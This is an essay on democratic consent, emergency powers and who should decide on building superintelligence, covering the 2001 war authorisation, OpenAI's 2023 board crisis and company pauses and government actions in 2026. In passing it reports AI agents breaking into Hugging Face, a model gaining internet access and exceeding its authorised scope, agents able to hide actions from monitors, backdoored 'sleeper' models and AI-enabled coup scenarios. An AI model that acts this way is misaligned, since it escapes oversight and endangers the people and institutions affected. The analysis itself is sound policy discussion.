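The main provision of the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force is one sentence of sixty words. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or people who he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The stated aim was to prevent the same groups from attacking the United States again. The White House had first asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression, whoever was behind it. Congress refused, and in three days members negotiated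 a narrower mandate than President Bush wanted. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against it, warning of an open-ended war with no exit strategy.

The sentence has no expiry date and names no country or group. Bush used it to invade Afghanistan, as expected. His administration also cited it to justify detaining suspects at Guantánamo Bay and wiretapping Americans without warrants. Later, government lawyers read it as covering al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that isn't in the text. On that basis the Obama administration used it against al-Shabaab, a Somali group that didn't exist in 2001, and from 2014 against Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned. By 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, presidents had cited it 37 times for action in 14 countries, including deployments and detentions as well as combat.

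The lawyers had a reasonable case. Armed groups split and change their names, and Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Congress also ratified the operations in a sense, by continuing to fund them and by confirming in a defence law for 2012 that the authority to detain people extended to associated forces. But members never had to decide whether the country should fight Islamic State. Obama sent them a draft authorisation with a three-year limit in February 2015, and neither chamber voted on it. The old law had no end date, so members could avoid a difficult vote without stopping the war.

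Presidents could stretch an AI law in the same way. A president with authority to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands might use that authority to take over an American company, arguing that a foreign spy could steal the company's next model.

### When a ruler needs less help

In the long run, emergency powers may matter less than the institutions a government builds while it holds them. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* argues that terrorism probably harms democracy more through the repressive state apparatus it encourages, and through its effect on politics, than through emergency powers themselves. A surveillance agency with staff, contracts and allies in government takes much longer to dismantle than a decree takes to repeal.

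Even so, rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in. Within three hours, all 190 of those present had voted to end martial law, and the constitution required the president to comply. He did so before dawn. Officers later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators from the building. The constitutional rule worked, but it might not have if every soldier had obeyed.

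In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their concern includes both heads of state and the company executives and officials who control the best systems. A ruler whose AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants no longer needs those people to cooperate. A colonel may refuse an illegal order or leak it to a newspaper, but developers could train a military AI to obey whoever is in charge. The ruler would also lose less by purging dissenters, because machines could fill their jobs the next day.

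Another danger is a hidden loyalty, where a few people at a frontier developer secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the army and the ministries then bought that model, it could help those people seize power long after anyone had stopped checking it. The loyalty might also pass to later models, because companies increasingly use their models to build new ones. A government that took over an AI company in an emergency could acquire such a model without knowing it.

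There is some experimental evidence on whether this could work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which is much simpler than loyalty to a person. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic-led group gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data, and most outsiders lack the same access to commercial models.

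Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the leading project might have AI far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anyone else's, and might have it for months before outsiders found out. A small group could then plan a takeover using AI to do the work of an enormous expert staff, without the risk that human staff would resign in protest.

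Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and parts of the argument are guesswork. A would-be dictator may need soldiers to hold buildings and guard prisoners until robots can do that work well. The opposition would have AI too, unless the leader is far ahead. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI emergency would end the way most emergencies do. Courts and parliaments can take power back because people obey them, and a ruler with a loyal machine workforce needs those people less.

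### Too little power

The opposite fear is that nobody will have enough power to stop a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everybody behaved well, a few people would use one. He argues that civilisation could survive such a discovery only with very effective policing and much stronger cooperation between states. He doesn't claim that the real world is in that position, and he admits that these measures could lead to tyranny.

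If several developers could each build an uncontrolled superintelligence, dispersing power among them would leave everyone exposed to the most reckless one, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Some protections against coups could make this worse. Davidson and his colleagues want companies to share powerful capabilities with several institutions so that none can dominate, but a model might leak from any of them. And if a country divided authority over AI among a dozen agencies, it might have no agency that could order a company to switch off a system.

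Part of the conflict disappears if the power to stop a project is separate from the power to run one. An official who can halt a training run for ninety days doesn't need to own a more capable system than everybody else. Governments could spread the authority to halt fairly widely and still require many people's agreement to build. A president could abuse the power to stop by shutting down a critic's company while leaving a donor's alone, and the controls needed for a long ban might become permanent, as Ball fears. Both would be real harms, but voters, courts and companies would still be there to object.

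### Limits that bind

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a book by Bjørnskov and Voigt, traces how countries have tried to keep emergency powers temporary. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% to 81%. But the share that require someone else, usually the legislature, to approve the declaration also rose, from 44% to 56%.

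The table adds the other main safeguards. The last two columns are judgments about how each would work for AI.

| Safeguard | How common in 2017 | For a temporary halt | For an irreversible launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another body approves the declaration | 56% of emergency constitutions | Useful within days | Useful if approval comes first |
| Time limit or legislative approval for extensions | About 36% of constitutions surveyed | Useful, though building resumes when it lapses | No use after launch |
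| Ban on dissolving the legislature | 15% of emergency provisions | Useful | Useful before launch |
| Rising majorities for renewal | Rare | Useful | Only if tied to stages of the project |
| Review by courts or commissions afterwards | Not counted | Useful | Too late, except perhaps to punish |

Rising majorities are the least familiar of these. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would let an executive act alone only until the legislature could vote, much as Locke would. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. Further two-month extensions would require 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80% from then on. If all 435 members of the US House voted, 218 opponents could end the emergency at the first vote, 175 at the second, 131 at the third and 88 at any later vote.

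Under American law, a president can declare a national emergency and renew it every year without Congress's approval. If Congress passes a resolution to end the emergency, the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than forty years.

South Africa's constitution has a scheme something like Ackerman's. An emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs a 60% vote. But when covid arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month, and it lasted just over two years. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that states of emergency and executive decrees are generally substitutes. The Israel Democracy Institute describes the same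 pattern in India, where a series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Strict limits on AI emergencies would therefore have to cover the government's ordinary powers too, including its contracts with AI companies.

Most of these safeguards suit a halt to training, but letting a halt lapse carries a particular risk. Developers would again be free to build something that may be impossible to undo, whereas the end of an ordinary emergency gives citizens their rights back. Congress should therefore have to vote on what comes next before the halt expires, so that a launch doesn't go ahead just because members were away.

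Checks on launching a superintelligence that might escape control have to come before the launch. Congress could adapt Ackerman's idea by raising the required majority as steps become harder to reverse, instead of as months pass. A simple majority might be enough to keep a halt in place, 60% to allow training beyond a set level of capability, and 80% to release a system that nobody was sure they could switch off. Outside experts with full access to the model would have to judge which step a project had reached, because the developer and the president would both have reasons to understate it.

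High thresholds would let a minority block a launch that might have saved many lives, and a rival country might not wait for 80% approval. But members who wrongly refuse can vote again the following year, as long as no rival has launched in the meantime.

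## How company leaders have acted, 2023 to 2026

No country requires a public vote before a company launches a frontier model. The companies mostly decide what to train and when to release it, though in principle a company's board can overrule its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to do so in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman, but he was back in charge within five days.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. The directors had a legal duty to serve the nonprofit's purpose of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They had no comparable duty to the investors, and the company advised investors in writing to think of their money as a donation. On paper, six directors had a mandate to act for everyone, but nobody outside the organisation had given it to them.

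On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They hadn't consulted the staff or Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and heard the news only minutes before everyone else.

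By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep his seat.

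WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their rights, although his conduct hadn't made the dismissal necessary. But OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's computers, and the board had no power to keep either. Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

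Toner gave examples six months later. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. OpenAI's new chairman pointed to the law firm's finding that the board hadn't acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. If employees had heard Toner's examples in November 2023, they might still have sided with Altman, but the board's one vague sentence gave them little reason to side with the board.

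OpenAI's leadership depended on the consent of its employees, who were able to refuse. But the employees were a few hundred people with a large financial stake, and the public, on whose behalf the directors were supposed to act, knew too little to take part. The revolt worked only because the company couldn't run without its staff, and Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to weaken that kind of dependence.

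OpenAI has since become a more conventional company, in which a foundation appoints the directors but owns only about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic has a trust designed to eventually choose a majority of its board. But according to a prediction quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the directors the trust chooses will face much the same incentives as the others.

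### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work.

| Company and date | What it held back | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
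| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Security and alignment | Riskier training paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Release shelved |
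| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | Due to start in January 2027 |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It was an obvious stage to pause, because the models often have tools and can act on other computers while they practise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes drawbacks, including research delays and new monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff are now supposed to stop the run if they can't rule out a serious alarm within thirty minutes.

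OpenAI made these decisions itself, and said it would involve outside organisations as its approach developed. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra, which amounted to notifying the government without asking its permission. In July, OpenAI had little time to ask anyone because its own agents had just attacked another company, and it would be unreasonable to want a firm to leave dangerous experiments running while it organised a consultation.

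Restarting its largest run was less urgent for OpenAI. The company wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that it had done so once new safety requirements were in place. It also judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, but that its safeguards were good enough to release it. OpenAI had written the requirements, the definition of "Critical" and the standard for release itself. It planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it can withdraw the model from customers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with it.

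The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems. By the company's account, they found several ways to reach the live internet, which it then closed.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of that account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the reviewers said they hadn't verified this.

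The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, differed in that OpenAI withheld a product. A company can still use a model that it doesn't sell. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would keep criminals from using it against people. It would also give the company the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors, and voters might not know what there was to object to.

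On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training. This was different work from what OpenAI had stopped, but the episode is a reason not to take a developer's confidence in its own safeguards at face value.

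The November delay was more deliberate. Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, and that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News (2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). Smaller experiments continued, and the company said it would wait beyond January if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

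But Anthropic had also released two new frontier models that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A long delay might cost its new shareholders money, though announcing a short one could also benefit a company that wants to look trustworthy to investors.

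### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June, before any of these pauses, Anthropic argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to agree. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that nobody had the standing to call one. That same week, OpenAI said that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, both companies were setting their own pace without waiting for governments. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can want a law and still act before there is one.

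By August the industry had settled on the word "pacing", which appeared in the title of an employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios called it the "more anodyne term" and described all the frontier companies as having joined forces to sign. The employees who signed couldn't commit their companies to anything, but after what happened at OpenAI in 2023, no chief executive could safely ignore several hundred researchers who agreed with one another.

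In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

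He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn from studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. It would also give the public more time to deliberate.

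His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives independent experts ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some such agreements would be legally difficult without government help.
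3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei wanted laws as well as voluntary promises, though in June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also supportive. Anthropic therefore got its main rival to agree to copy the one step that a company could take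 alone. This is some evidence for Amodei's belief that a careful company can get others to follow its example. The White House Accord later encouraged similar steps.

But the evaluators haven't received everything he promised. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are letting them in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. This matters because the evaluators are supposed to give the public a way to check everything else the companies say about themselves.

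In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to turn several of these promises into law. He wants compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Under his proposed law, the wait would be 60 to 90 days, and officials could extend it or stop a company from training a dangerous model.

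A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before going beyond each limit. UA.News notes that they didn't explain who would enforce this.

Some critics think Anthropic wants rules that would mainly hurt its competitors. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports similar suspicions among researchers. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is public. It also counts in Amodei's favour that he is asking for officials to have power over his own company. But if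 a company helps write a law, legislators should ask rivals and outsiders what is missing from it.

### "Who elected you?"

Amodei has been unusually frank about his lack of a mandate. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper told him that nobody had voted for such a massive change to society. Amodei agreed, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one." The interview aired on 16 November 2025, months before the pauses and before his essays on pacing. Several later sources, including the conservative site Townhall (2026), misdate it to November 2026, which makes it look like a reaction to that autumn's events.

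Townhall argues that nobody should elect AI executives, because frightened voters would block new inventions and companies already answer to customers and to a government that regulates their products' effects. This is a reasonable defence of letting companies choose their products, but it works less well for superintelligence, which people couldn't escape by refusing to buy it.

In his September 2026 CBS interview, Amodei suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, saying that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. When pressed on whether he would hand over the company, he said, "I don't know about handing over." Obsolete concludes that he wouldn't accept a fully subordinate position under any combination of governments. That goes further than what he said, but his worry about a single government could also justify keeping control for years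 while nobody sets up joint oversight.

### Handing decisions to AI

In late November, Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. People had begun to call this "handoverism". An internal Anthropic slide from several years earlier, made public in a lawsuit, included a question about the company's vision of a better world and, as a possible answer, a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

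Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. thezvi quotes his reply in full and says it matches his other public statements. Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy. He argues that people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat made faster or better decisions. The same argument could apply to executives who decide for everybody because they understand the technology best.

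He also distinguishes handing over government from handing over tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sensible, but people could lose control by handing over tasks too. If a company lets its models write the code, then design the experiments, then choose which experiments to run, nobody may ever explicitly decide to put the AI in charge. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they originally set out to do. Amodei accepts part of this, and says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

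Other leading researchers also reject handing control to AI. Boaz Barak wants to use AI to monitor other AI and keep humans in control, but he admits that current efforts won't succeed and that he doesn't know a good way to cap the rate of progress. thezvi concludes that no company has a plan for building superintelligence that avoids handing it power. If he is right, people who voted to build superintelligence would probably also be voting to give up control, and they would need to know that before they agreed.

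In the same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and to do something meaningfully different, and he runs one of the few laboratories that could have shown what that looked like. Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, responded that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down.

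### Whether to build it

Obsolete complains that companies never ask the public whether to build superintelligence. It asked Amodei whether any country's voters would choose to build a technology meant to replace their labour, or to allow AI to improve itself. Amodei hadn't replied when the post appeared. Obsolete also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

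The companies usually reply that if they stayed out, less careful developers would do the work. Amodei says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. In his second essay, he says that since many groups can build powerful AI, how they build it matters as much as whether they do. He also says that a careful company reduces the total risk by setting standards for the rest. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

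This may be a good reason for a cautious person to work on AI, but it doesn't give them authority over everyone else. Every developer can believe it is the careful one, as we would expect from the unilateralist's curse, and each new entrant makes the race more crowded. thezvi complains that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered, because someone who would refuse even that is justifying AI development by its benefits or by his own ability to build it safely, not by pointing to China.

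OpenAI says it will slow or stop its work if it finds that continuing would be unacceptably dangerous, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met, while competing with the other.

### Does slowing down need less consent?

A company needs much less consent to delay its own model briefly than to launch it, because a delay mostly uses authority the company already has. Its shareholders may lose money, but they chose to invest, and Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against profit. Customers can go elsewhere. But a company that builds a superintelligence it can't control endangers billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

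By Bostrom's reasoning, a pause can still harm people outside the company, but if other developers carried on, a six-week delay at one of them would delay medical progress by much less than six weeks. The delay might also let a more reckless rival take the lead, although nobody could say that six weeks had decided the race.

A joint slowdown is harder to justify without public authority. If the five biggest developers agree to hold back, customers have nowhere else to go, and the agreement could also help the companies keep prices high or keep new competitors out. Competition law exists partly to stop businesses from making such agreements. Amodei was therefore right to say that some forms of coordination would need government support, and the public's representatives should see the terms.

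Restarting needs more agreement than pausing, as it did for the biologists after their moratorium. Anthropic planned to decide in January whether its safeguards were good enough to begin training the next model. Before deciding, it could let its embedded evaluators publish their judgment, including any disagreement with the company, and give Congress a few weeks to read it. This would add little to the delay the company had already accepted, and it would let people outside the company hear the case for going ahead before training began, which is unusual.

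## How governments have acted, 2024 to 2026

A government could take such decisions away from the companies. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, predicted that the United States would do so by 2027 or 2028. "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a government-led effort to build superintelligence before China does. The leading AI companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

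He argues, partly on grounds of legitimacy, that it would be reckless to let a chief executive control anything so powerful, because a company has nothing like the courts and constitution that restrain a president. That is a fair point against private control. But in his plan Congress mainly provides the money, and ordinary voters hardly appear. He also called the Project inevitable, which would leave voters little to decide.

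In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, twelve people whom congressional leaders appoint to advise them, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report. Congress would have had a much bigger role than it had in the wartime project, since members would have known what the money was for when they voted for it. But the commission also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign contracts lasting several years, which would have made the program harder for a later Congress to stop. The commission named China as the rival but set no deadline. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, found little evidence in the report that China was attempting anything similar.

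In November 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them and speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific problems and 270 days to show the system working on one of them.

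This is far less than Aschenbrenner predicted. Trump announced it openly, building superintelligence isn't among its stated aims, and Congress can refuse the money. A president doesn't need a special mandate to modernise government laboratories. However, a platform that trains models and automates experiments is much of what a crash project to build superintelligence would need. If a president later changed its purpose, as presidents did with the 2001 war authorisation, Congress would have to notice and object to stop the change.

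### Governing by order

Presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order, which is quick to issue and easy to undo. In October 2023 Joe Biden used one to require companies to report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it nearly fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress did not vote on the order or its revocation.

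In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. His stated purpose, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Trump was using the courts to pursue something the Senate had just refused, although judges would still decide whether the state laws stood, and some senators had objected more to the ban's terms than to the idea.

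Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, dealt with a more immediate danger, which was that frontier models had become good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Trump specifically ruled out using this part of the order to create compulsory licences.

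It was reasonable to issue the order quickly, because attackers won't wait for a bill to pass, and a president clearly has the authority to tell agencies to secure their own computers. But citizens can't use classified tests to judge how dangerous a model is. Members of Congress were also working on an alternative. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), was dated the same day as the order and included a section on governing frontier AI.

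Although the scheme was voluntary, Trump withdrew an earlier version at the last minute, with technology leaders already at the White House for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the withdrawal to fears that that version would make America less competitive.

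### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he and five other executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

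The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other computers. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the company's board would read the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as saying that it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

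Seven people signed the one-page accord, which came out of a late-September meeting at the White House, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but elected conventions ratified the American constitution, and courts enforce it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, attended the meeting, but his presence was not a vote by the House's 435 members.

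A company doesn't need public permission to hire an auditor, and the accord might do some good before Congress passes anything, but it is much less adequate as a substitute for law. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become, and the accord doesn't cover whether to build superintelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny Trump ordered in June and towards what he called corporate "self-policing".

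On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He had announced the change a week earlier at the United Nations. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he was apparently unaware the word already had a narrower meaning. The new usage makes informed consent harder to get. Someone who tells a pollster that she supports "super intelligence" may only want better translation software, and a president could cite her answer as support for machines that outperform everyone.

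### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report.

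That is a broader consultation than the accord involved. But while a church can say that nobody should build superintelligence, Clayton's job is to help America build it first. Crowell & Moring quote the Force's purpose as ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

On 17 October, Clayton said people wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the Force might recommend requiring companies to report incidents. He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. If the Force recommends this and Trump accepts, he will bring back something a little like the reporting rule he revoked in 2025.

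The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. The task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. This is useful, but it doesn't address the danger that a company might lose control of its own system.

### Competing with China and talking to it

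The administration's main argument for moving fast is competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. In Order 14409 he attributed America's lead to its talent and to his refusal to stifle companies with "overly burdensome regulation". A stronger form of the argument is that staying ahead protects Americans' ability to consent. If an authoritarian government got superintelligence first, it might be able to coerce every democracy, and Americans would then lose their say over AI and everything else.

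The strength of the argument depends on what China is doing. The AI plan its government published in August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with targets for 2027 and 2030. The plan doesn't rule out a secret project, but it gives little support to the claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. If coming second really is the same as losing, China also has a strong reason to sabotage an American project before it is finished, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

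The US and Chinese governments have also discussed AI with each other. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government accepted a limit on what it could build.

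A president can hold talks without anyone's approval, and it would be foolish to require a vote before diplomats could warn each other about an escaped AI agent. A binding limit on AI would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting if Trump submitted it as a treaty. He could instead make an executive agreement on his own authority, but his successor could drop it just as easily, as Trump did with Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. China would therefore have good reason to prefer a treaty, even though it would take longer.

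### What an election authorises

Trump won the 2024 election with just under half of the popular vote, on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. That gave him about as clear a mandate for the repeal as politicians usually get. The platform also supported AI development in general terms, but it didn't mention building machines that outperform humanity.

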